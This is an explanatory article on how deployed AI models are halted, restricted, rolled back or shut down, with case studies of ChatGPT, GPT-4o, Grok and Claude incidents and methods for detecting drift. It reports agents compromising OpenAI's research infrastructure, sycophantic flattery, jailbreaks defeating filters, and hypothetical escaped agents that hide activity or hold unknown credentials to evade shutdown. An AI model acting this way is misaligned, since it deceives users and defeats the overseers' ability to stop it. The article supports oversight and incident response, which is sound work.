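# Emergency shutdown and automated usage limits for deployed AI models

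## How a public AI model is served, and the ways it can be stopped

Emergency shutdown of an AI model means withdrawing it from users at short notice because of something it is doing or might do. Suppose a chatbot with millions of users starts endorsing plainly false claims or opening files unrelated to users' tasks. Staff at the company can see an *anomaly*, which is behaviour outside the range they would expect from the model's past. They do not yet have a *diagnosis*, which is an understanding of the cause good enough to predict what will fix the problem. The cause could be a botched update or an attack. While they look for it, they can leave the model running, limit it, go back to an earlier version or shut it down, and any of these choices could be wrong.

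The last option is often called a "kill switch". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares it to the safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. The comparison is loose because a public model is a chain of separate services, some of which belong to different companies, and nearly every service has its own switch. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, calls the AI switch "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality" in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), and contrasts it with the one big switch that stops all the machines in a factory.

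### From a request to an answer

A request comes either from the company's own app or website or from another firm's software, which connects to the model through an application programming interface (API). The company can shut off either channel and keep the other running. For example, it can take its chat app offline while still answering requests from a hospital's software through the API.

The company's servers then check the account behind the request, including whether it is in good standing and how much it has used that hour. At this point staff can suspend one person or a whole corporate customer. They can also set *automated limits*, which are usage ceilings that software enforces without a human decision each time. How well the check works depends on how much the company knows about its users. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a plan for how AI developers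 should respond to incidents after release, notes that paying users are fairly easy to identify, while people who reach the model through somebody else's product may not be.

Next the text goes to an input *classifier*, a smaller automated system that labels requests as permitted or not. An output classifier does the same for the model's answer. Engineers can make either classifier stricter, or extend it to a new subject, without changing the model.

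The hidden instructions and the model sit between the two classifiers. The company adds its instructions (the "system prompt") to the user's text, and these typically set the tone, the rules and the available tools. If odd behaviour began with an edit to the instructions, restoring the old wording may end it. A business that uses the API usually writes its own instructions, so it can introduce a fault that the developer cannot easily repair.

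The combined text then reaches the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Many servers hold copies of the weights, and an inference engine, the software that runs the model, generates the answer. Companies can turn off individual servers, but a powerful system runs on so many that no single switch shuts it down, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. If an operator controls the software that distributes requests, it is easier to stop sending requests to one version of the model, or to all of them.

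The best public description of a switch at this link covers research work, not the public service. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Control Room*, describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* explains the steps. Each job receives an identifying number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it passes that number to the inference engine, which queries Control Room before generating anything. If staff or a monitoring system have terminated the job, the engine generates no output. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of recent permissions, which saves the system from handling every query afresh.

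Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI put the switch in the engine because the code for research jobs is scattered and changes constantly, whereas every request must go through one of a few uniform paths in the inference layer. The system also fails closed, so the engines deny all requests if Control Room goes down. According to Raj, OpenAI's public service is more centralised than its research systems and already has its own tools for taking models down, so the 35-second figure does not apply to ChatGPT. The figure also excludes the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do.

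Many models can also use tools, such as web search or a program that runs computer code. Software around the model carries out each call to a tool and returns the result. Operators can withdraw a single tool, or withdraw them all and leave a model that can only write. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular favours sending tool calls through a gateway where staff can watch for sudden spikes or unusually large data pulls, as IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* reports. OpenAI shut down an internal tool of this kind on July 20, 2026, after finding that its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had compromised its research infrastructure. The tool was a service that supplied containers, the closed-off environments in which code runs, to OpenAI's training work, and the company then restored it with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief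 scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. A company whose public model runs code could shut down its containers in the same way.

The developer does not control every route to its model. Cloud companies also resell access, as Amazon does through its Bedrock platform. They have their own account controls and may run the model on their own servers. If the developer closes its API, customers can still use the model through the cloud company until someone closes that access too. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to keep control over access, to take particular care where a partner holds the weights, and to establish in customer contracts, before any emergency, that they may limit or withdraw the service.

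Customers can also stop their own agents. A firm that runs agents on Bedrock can give each one an identity and later revoke its access, as Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises in IT Brew. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft sells "Agent Kill Switch", which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account. These controls protect the customer who uses them but leave the model available to everyone else.

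### Halt, restriction, rollback and full shutdown

A *halt* stops a model from serving some or all requests until someone decides to resume. For example, a company might stop answering all requests that include an uploaded file until a manager approves restarting, while ordinary chat continues.

A *restriction* keeps the model available while limiting its users, its rate of use, its features or its tools. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a company raises the number of prompts per hour that customers may send. Users discover that agents, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, can now run continuously. Journalists then find that a political opposition has used such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents are caught stealing trade secrets about computer chips. The company keeps the model online but restores the old cap for everyone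 except a list of safety-critical customers, such as emergency services.

The line between a halt and a restriction is not sharp, and a user who can no longer upload files may not care which it is. But a halt ends only when a person decides to end it, while a restriction can be permanent.

A *rollback* replaces the current version of a model, or of its instructions or serving software, with an earlier one. If an update makes a model flatter its users, the company can send their requests to the previous version, and most users will hardly notice. A rollback only fixes problems that the change introduced. An older version may be just as vulnerable to a new *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues therefore allow for withdrawing one or more previous versions along with the current one when it is unclear whether a rollback would help.

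A *full shutdown* removes a model from every channel the public can use to reach it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because of fabricated output. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as evidence that shutdown is not an unusual response, but they add that neither model had been up long enough for other products to depend on it. A company that shuts down an established model needs a *fallback*, which is a weaker model, another provider or a human process that takes over when the model is unavailable.

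A restriction can also become a full shutdown when the company cannot apply it only to the users it targets. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not verify nationality at scale, so the result was in effect a worldwide shutdown. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* notes that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

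### Five classes of response

The responses open to a developer vary in scope. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien and colleagues sort them into five classes and intend developers to combine them.

The first way to restrict a model is to limit who can use it. A blocklist bars particular people or groups because of past or expected misuse. An allowlist names those who may have access, or fuller access than others. In an emergency, a company with an allowlist ready can cut off everyone not on it and keep serving users such as ambulance dispatchers.

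Rate limits cap how many prompts users can submit in a given time, or how many calls the model can make to outside software. The company can also cap the total number of users or of applications built on the model. These caps make bad answers accumulate more slowly, but they do not make any single answer safer. They therefore help much more against harms like mass-produced misinformation than against harms that a single answer could cause.

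The third class covers capabilities and features. A developer can shorten the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) or reset a session after a set number of prompts. It can filter outputs that look like malware or the genome of a virus, or stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes). It can also try to train a dangerous capability out of the model. However, O'Brien and colleagues concede that one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, only steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing the capability.

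The developer can limit what the model is used for by prohibiting high-stakes applications such as self-driving cars, offering a narrower version that does one job, or stopping the model from browsing the web and operating other software. To enforce a ban on an application, the developer has to find out what its customers are doing, which requires checking who they are.

The last class, shutdown, includes several different acts. *Market removal* ends public access to the model, but the weights remain in storage, engineers can keep testing them, and the company can restore the service when it chooses. *Powering off* cuts electricity to the part of the data centre that hosts the model. This stops both public and internal use on those machines, along with anything else they were running, but weights in permanent storage survive. *Decommissioning* destroys the model by deleting data or physically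 destroying equipment, and it cannot be undone if no copy remains. It may also destroy evidence that investigators would need to find the cause. O'Brien and colleagues add a moratorium, under which the company may not redeploy the model until independent reviewers approve.

In their second invented case, a company decides to take its model off the market because every narrower measure has failed. The weights of a rival's powerful model leak, and people use it to devise prompts that defeat the company's filters faster than its staff can patch them. Dangerous output gets through, including a process for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping its own model available to approved customers only, but decides against it because attackers with the leaked model could break into the approved accounts.

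Staff in that story know what is wrong, and the classification as a whole depends on such knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to choose their tools by threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm and by what route. Developers have no such account for an anomaly they haven't diagnosed. To block users or filter outputs, they need to know which users to block or what bad outputs look like. Capping everyone's use or shutting the model down requires far less knowledge, but affects far more people who have done nothing wrong.

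### Levels of intervention and their owners

Feldgoise and colleagues group possible switches by the part of the technical system they act on. These *intervention levels* range from the chips and buildings a model needs to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more *intervention owners*, the parties with the technical control to carry out an order. An owner need not be the company that made the model.

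At every level, the action can be narrow or broad. On the network, an owner can block one address or sever the connections among many. In the physical infrastructure, an owner can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Broader action causes more collateral damage, so the CSET paper recommends that whoever gives the order establish where the incident originates, which mechanism would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. This requires knowing where the problem is, but not why the model misbehaves. Blocking an address or an API account may be enough to stop a criminal using a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped its test environment unnoticed may require several broad measures at once and coordination among their owners.

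*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, sets out the possible responses to an AI system that has escaped its operator's control as a series of escalating steps, and gives a reason why each might fail.

| Step | Who can take it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | Developer, or the firm that deploys the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
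| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts or credentials that its operators do not know about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines that the developer does not control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or does not respond, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
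| 6. Cut off grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power, the option at the bottom of the table, a weak backstop, partly because data centres in two recent events lost their grid connection and kept running on their own backup power. A company that serves its own model should seldom need this option, because stopping the model can be simple if the company controls the servers. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tells Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", but that doing the same on a global scale would be almost impossible.

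Some engineers want another switch inside the chips. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, speaking as OpenAI's head of hardware, argued that safety work in software assumes people can always turn off the hardware, and he wanted real-time kill switches in the computing clusters to ensure that they could. Nitzberg suggests a keep-alive signal, a message that a chip must receive from the authorities every minute to keep working. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar operating licence for chips in 2024. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

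### What no switch reaches

Developers cannot control a model's weights once someone has published or copied them. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models, such as Meta's Llama 2, from their plan because the restrictions they discuss would be largely unenforceable on them. The developer can stop offering the file for download, but people who already have it can keep running it. According to Mondaq, a remote switch on a local device would need some way to access the device and would work only as long as the owner did not disable it. Copies are also hard to find, because serving a model takes far less computing power than training it and can happen at smaller, less visible sites.

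A developer can lose the ability to shut down its model even if nobody steals or publishes the weights. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model, fine-tunes it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to switch the agent off. When the agent begins breaking into hospitals and utilities, even a complete shutdown of the developer's own service does not stop it.

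An agent can also keep running after it loses access to the model it started with. Agents consist of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says that the harness can be 20 or 30 lines of code, and that if one provider cuts it off, it can connect to another, in the United States or abroad. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. Most companies facing an anomaly don't need such a guarantee. Switching models removes a fault in the original model's weights, but a fault in the harness or in the purpose of the person running it carries over to the new model, and the first company has stopped only its own part in the harm.

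Halting a model prevents further answers, but it doesn't undo what people and programs have already done with earlier ones. By the time a company halts its model, a customer may have merged faulty code into a product, a patient may have followed bad advice, and an agent may have sent payments or created passwords for itself on someone else's system. Somebody still has to find the code, warn the patient and cancel the passwords, which requires records of what the model did before it stopped.

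## Abnormal behaviour and its possible causes

Staff who must decide whether to halt a model often start with little information. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI told its API customers in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating degraded performance of its model GPT-6.1 Sol. The company gave no cause and was still checking how the problem affected users.

An *anomaly* is an observation of abnormal behaviour, and it is easy to confuse with a fault, an incident or a hazard. A *fault* is a defect in part of the system, such as a wrong line of code or a failing chip. An *incident* is an event that harms people or interrupts a service they rely on. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so yet.

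A fault, an anomaly and a hazard can each exist without the others. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a workaround hid one fault in the company's servers until August 2025, so for months the fault caused no anomaly. A model that would explain how to culture a pathogen to anyone who found the right phrasing is a hazard even when every measurement looks normal. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). This was an anomaly, but nobody found it especially alarming.

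A company halts a model because it fears harm, but its staff usually see only abnormal behaviour. They need at least a rough idea of the cause to judge how dangerous the behaviour is.

### Five kinds of cause

The same symptom can have different causes. On June 17, 2024, a bug made ChatGPT return empty answers, according to OpenAI (2024). On February 19, 2025, many users got empty answers again, this time because a misconfigured internal experiment had caused a surge of traffic that overwhelmed the servers, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025). The two failures would have looked the same to users, but OpenAI stabilised the service in February by temporarily rejecting requests from free users, which would not have fixed the bug of the previous June.

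*Serving faults* occur in the software or hardware that runs the model. They can make a good model produce gibberish even though its weights are unchanged. A fault may affect only one type of chip, so two people who send the same question can get answers of very different quality.

*Changes to the model or its instructions* range from retraining the weights to editing one sentence of the system prompt. They are easy to suspect because the company made them and knows when. But a large company changes something nearly every day, so almost any symptom will appear shortly after an update, and it is easy to blame that update wrongly.

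A *change in use* can cause abnormal behaviour even when the company's own system has not changed. If a murder by poison is in the news and thousands of people ask a chatbot about the poison, the number of refusals jumps, although the model treats each question as it would have a week earlier. Users may also have found a new jailbreak and shared it. A chatbot that searches the web can start giving different answers because the web has changed.

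*Measurement errors* create anomalies that exist only in the figures. If engineers install a stricter classifier for harmful outputs, the count may double overnight even though the outputs have not changed. When OpenAI looked for other creatures that its models mentioned too often, it identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Measurement can also miss real problems, so a company's tests may look normal while its users complain.

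A model may also have an unnoticed *disposition*, a tendency it acquired in training. The disposition can first appear without any change to the service, for example when someone asks a new kind of question or gives the model a new tool.

The goblins are a well-documented example of a tendency spreading beyond the setting in which it was trained. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to offer a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. One of the reward signals, the scores that determine which answers training encourages, favoured playful metaphors about creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions of creatures became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same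 proportion without them. Some of the model's own text mentioning goblins then went into the data for further training, which strengthened the habit.

Training can give a model a habit that is at most a nuisance, such as a fondness for goblins, but it could instil a worse one in the same way. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers six reports of more troubling behaviour that OpenAI disclosed in 2026. Strange behaviour alone is not enough to show that a model has an underlying disposition, because a bad instruction or a determined user can make it say the same things. Several causes can also act together.

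### Two serving faults: ChatGPT in 2024 and Claude in 2025

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began producing nonsense, and developers reported nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). Language models write by choosing *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers, partly at random according to their probabilities. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the nonsense to an update meant to improve the user experience. The small programs that do the model's arithmetic gave wrong results on certain configurations of graphics chips. The model therefore chose slightly wrong numbers, and the corresponding words made no sense together.

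Gizmodo reported that OpenAI announced its investigation at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time. Seven minutes later, according to its status page, the company had identified the issue and was repairing it. That is impressively quick, but it is measured from the first public notice, and OpenAI did not publish the time of the first bad answer or the share of users who received one. Its notices do not mention a halt or any competing explanations. ChatGPT was working normally the next day.

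A decline in the quality of a model's answers is harder to recognise than gibberish, which is obvious from a single answer. In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had become worse, but Anthropic's staff could not at first tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. They opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had grown more frequent and persistent. Anthropic denied that it had lowered quality to cope with demand, and eventually found three overlapping faults in its servers.

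The oldest fault was a routing error. From August 5, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to how requests were spread across servers accidentally sent more of them to the wrong place. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the original, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Although most requests were routed correctly, around 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

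On August 25, Anthropic also installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or made obvious syntax errors in code. The company rolled this change back on September 2.

A repair exposed the third fault. Claude's software ranks candidates for the next token by probability. The model computes these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, could carry out some steps with 32-bit numbers. Different parts of the calculation could then give different results for which token was the most probable, and the software sometimes dropped the best candidate altogether. Engineers had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. On August 26, 2025, they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround,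 not knowing that it had also masked a bug in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together.

Staff first saw the effect in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on September 4. They deployed a fix for the routing error the same day, but it did not reach every cloud platform until September 18. Anthropic then declared too early that the problems were solved. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), a blog post of September 9, quotes a notice that listed the bug in Haiku and Sonnet as resolved. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company found the same bug in Opus 3 three days later and announced that it had identified the root causes.

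About four weeks passed between the first complaints and Anthropic's first rollback, and more than five before the company could explain all three faults. Anthropic describes rollbacks and repairs but does not mention a shutdown. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes and can still reach the right final answer on a benchmark. The company had also released changes to small groups first, but this did not help because its tests could not detect the faults.

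### A flattering update and an offensive chatbot

Before OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in April 2025, some expert testers felt that the new version behaved slightly oddly. But the automated tests generally looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the model. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that it was wrong to trust these results over the testers.

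The rollout of the new ChatGPT model began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Staff monitored early use for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began returning all of ChatGPT to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

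OpenAI acted before it had diagnosed the problem, and on May 2, a week after the full release, it published what it called an early assessment. Staff had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and this signal sometimes favours agreeable answers. Together the changes seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not say how many encountered the flattering version.

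On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler on X, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's staff noticed the posts that morning. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that the company said it was working to remove them and had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok posts it. xAI then disabled the chatbot on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's later timeline, which puts the start of the trouble at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and the halt 16 hours later, at around 3 p.m.

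People offered several explanations over the following days. On July 9, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put much of the blame on users who had manipulated it. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to the July 4 weekend, when xAI changed its public instructions for Grok to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Late on July 11, xAI blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions.

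To find the harmful lines, xAI's staff ran ablations, in which they removed parts of the system one by one and compared the results. They singled out three instructions, which were to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. With these instructions, Grok tended to echo extremist views already in the thread. If xAI is right, Musk's explanation was also partly right, since hostile users supplied much of what Grok repeated. Engadget quotes no figure from the company for the share of posts or users affected.

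xAI's account may be incomplete. According to The Daily Dot, users were also circulating strange Grok posts from as early as July 5, two days before the update that xAI blamed. The public instructions from the holiday weekend could have contributed to those posts, since the instructions' wording resembles one of the three lines that xAI later removed. The earlier posts may also have been unrelated to either change.

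A week after the halt, xAI faced a similar symptom in its new model, Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, according to an xAI statement that Willison (2025) quotes. xAI adjusted the model's instructions. Deleting the instructions behind the July 8 posts could not have prevented this, because Grok's own posts were by then part of the online material about Grok.

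### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

Anthropic had a similar episode in the spring of 2026. In early March it began investigating complaints that Claude Code had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again describes three overlapping causes, but this time they were in the product around the model. The company quickly confirmed that its API and the software that runs the model were unaffected.

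On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning Claude does before answering, in order to shorten long waits. It reversed this on April 7, after users said they preferred better answers. On March 26, it released a change intended to delete a session's old reasoning once, if the user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software instead deleted old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but lost track of why it had chosen to do what it was doing, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

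The last change, made on April 16, was an instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. When engineers later removed instructions one line at a time and used a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3 percent drop in performance. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

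Stella Laurenzo, a customer, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026) notes that the symptoms she reported closely match Anthropic's later account of the decline, though the company did not verify every claim.

In these five episodes, the companies acted fastest when the symptom was obvious. OpenAI fixed the gibberish and xAI halted Grok within hours, but Anthropic twice took about a month to undo anything when the complaint was that answers had become somewhat worse. Only xAI halted a service. The table counts time from the first known symptom unless it gives another starting point.

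| Case | First symptom | First action | Cause the company gave | Share affected | Time to action | Time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, February 2024 | Invented words, broken sentences | Repair of the serving software | Wrong arithmetic on some graphics chips | Not published | 7 minutes from the first public notice | 7 minutes from the first public notice |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Flattery and excessive agreement | New instructions on April 27, rollback from April 28 | Several training changes combined (early assessment) | Not published | About 2 days from full release | 1 week from full release, still provisional |
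| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | Posts removed and chatbot halted on X, July 8 | Old instructions brought back by an update | Not published | Hours | About 3 days |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Complaints of worse answers | Rollback on September 2 | Routing error, faulty configuration, compiler bug | Routing error: 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | About 4 weeks | More than 5 weeks |
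| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Complaints of weaker, forgetful work | Default setting restored on April 7 | Less reasoning, deletion bug, length limit | Not published | About a month | Six to seven weeks |

### How investigators find the cause

Evidence can disappear quickly because a rollback replaces the faulty version and servers may overwrite their logs. Before changing anything, staff should save the full prompts and answers, the time of each, and the versions of the weights, instructions, classifiers and serving software that produced them. They should also record which server handled each request. Without that detail, Anthropic's misrouted answers would have looked random. A company that records all this routinely can halt a model at once without losing the evidence.

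Keeping all records conflicts with users' privacy. Anthropic limits when engineers may read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, and it found that these limits made bugs harder to identify and reproduce. It promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and asked users to keep sending examples. Customers often have useful records of their own, such as Laurenzo's session files.

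Investigators also need to record what they saw separately from what they think it means. "Claude inserted Thai characters into answers to English prompts" is an observation that an engineer can check. "Claude has become stupid" or "the company is saving money" is an interpretation, and a team that adopts one too soon may stop looking for other explanations. Musk's remark that Grok was too compliant described part of what happened but gave no indication that an update had revived old instructions.

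Comparing platforms and versions is an easy way to narrow the search for a cause. The Thai characters appeared on Anthropic's own API but not on other companies' cloud platforms, which suggested a fault in Anthropic's servers rather than in the weights. Likewise, in 2026 the API worked normally while Claude Code did not, so staff could concentrate on the product. Engineers also ran the code behind the token-selection bug on ordinary processors, where it gave correct results, which helped them show that the problem arose on the TPUs.

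Comparing users can be just as informative. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI reasoned that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly, so it looked for the cause in that personality's training.

Next, engineers can replay the requests that went wrong. Since the model chooses its words partly at random, one good answer is weak evidence that there is no fault. If a fault affects 0.8 percent of requests independently of one another, the chance of missing it in *n* attempts is 0.992 to the power *n*. An engineer would need 373 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault, but only 18 if it affected 16 percent of requests. These figures hold only if the engineer recognises a bad answer, which is harder when the fault slightly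 weakens the model's reasoning than when it inserts stray Thai characters.

A replay must also recreate the conditions of the original request. Anthropic's token-selection bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. Two unrelated experiments hid the Claude Code deletion bug from most of the staff who tried to reproduce it, and the bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The change that caused it had passed human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

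The most direct test is to undo recent changes one at a time and see whether the symptom stops. This works well when a single change is responsible but can mislead when there are several. If either of two updates is enough to make a model flatter people, undoing one leaves the flattery in place because of the other, so engineers who undo and restore each in turn will wrongly conclude that neither is responsible. If the updates cause flattery only together, undoing either one ends it, and engineers may blame that one alone. The GPT-4o update seems to have been closer to this second case, and testing each change separately before release had not revealed the problem.

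### When undoing a change is enough

In an emergency, a company can restore the last version that worked and look for the cause afterwards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This works without a diagnosis because it removes every change made since that version, including whatever caused the problem. Staff need to know roughly when the problem began and still have a usable copy of the earlier version.

If a symptom stops after engineers undo a change, that does not prove the change caused it, since usage may have shifted at the same time. They can check by reintroducing the change on a test system, but sometimes they have no symptom to test for. Anthropic never reproduced the token-selection bug in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. This was sensible because Anthropic lost little by doing so, though it could not be sure the rollback had fixed anything.

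Undoing a change can also remove a symptom without fixing the fault. When Anthropic restored its earlier software, the defective shortcut was still in the compiler, and another update could have exposed it again. The company therefore replaced the shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient method, and worked with the compiler's engineers on a fix.

A rollback fails when the cause lies outside what it replaces, such as a new jailbreak or a web meme, or when the older version already has the bad disposition. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. But OpenAI had started training the next model, GPT-5.5, before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, to keep goblins out of answers, which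 suppressed the habit but left it in the weights.

A rollback changes a running service, so it can itself cause failures. During the ChatGPT outage of June 2024, OpenAI began a rollback because of a problem with its inference engine. Recent changes elsewhere in its infrastructure made another part of the system fail during the rollback, and further failures followed. At one point, most requests to ChatGPT were failing.

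## Detecting a change in a running service

A company can undo a harmful change only after somebody notices it, and noticing twice took about a month with Claude. A popular model answers millions of requests a day, far more than people can read, so staff rely on summary figures and statistical tests that alert them when a figure has moved more than chance would explain.

### What each signal can miss

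Error rates and response times are the easiest figures to collect. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical monitor at Microsoft, which raises an alarm if more than 4 percent of a service's calls to other software fail within an hour. Such a monitor quickly detects a crashed server, but it counts a fluent wrong answer as a success. In 14.5 percent of the severe incidents the study examined, the service returned results without an error, but the content was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned.

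User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. People reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, compared with 13.7 percent in its other cloud services. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the AI services being new, with monitors that Microsoft had often adapted from older products. But reports can arrive late, and they are hard to combine. InfoQ notes that when Claude Code got worse in 2026, users described very different symptoms because each of the three changes responsible affected a different portion of traffic on its own schedule. Some problems also produce few complaints, because people who enjoy flattery seldom object to it and people who have found a working jailbreak have no reason to report it.

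A classifier can check all traffic, but it misses kinds of harm it was not trained to recognise. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends watching for shifts in the classifier's confidence as well as its flags. If a classifier flags every answer that scores above 0.9 and typical scores climb from 0.2 to 0.6, the number of flags may stay the same even though the answers have changed a great deal.

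A rise in the refusal rate, the share of requests the model declines, may mean that the model has started declining requests it used to accept, or only that people are asking for different things. The rate can also stay level when two problems offset each other, for instance if the model starts refusing ordinary medical questions just as a new jailbreak stops it from refusing requests for malware.

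For agents, the company can also count tool actions, such as deleting files or connecting to unfamiliar addresses. These counts can help detect a dangerous agent whose text looks harmless. They don't detect harm done by words alone, and they may not distinguish an agent that steals documents from one that summarises them for its owner, because both may use the same file-reading tool.

### Asking the same questions again

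All these figures depend partly on what users ask. To remove that influence, a company can ask the model the same test questions every day and compare the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) begins with a null test, which compares two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, so only a larger difference is evidence that the model has changed.

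Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or access than its task needs, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Kaplan worded each question six ways. Answers to the same question tend to agree, so Kaplan treats the question as the unit of evidence. If the six answers always agreed, an analyst who counted all 180 answers in each set of 30 questions as independent would understate the margin of error by a factor of about 2.4.

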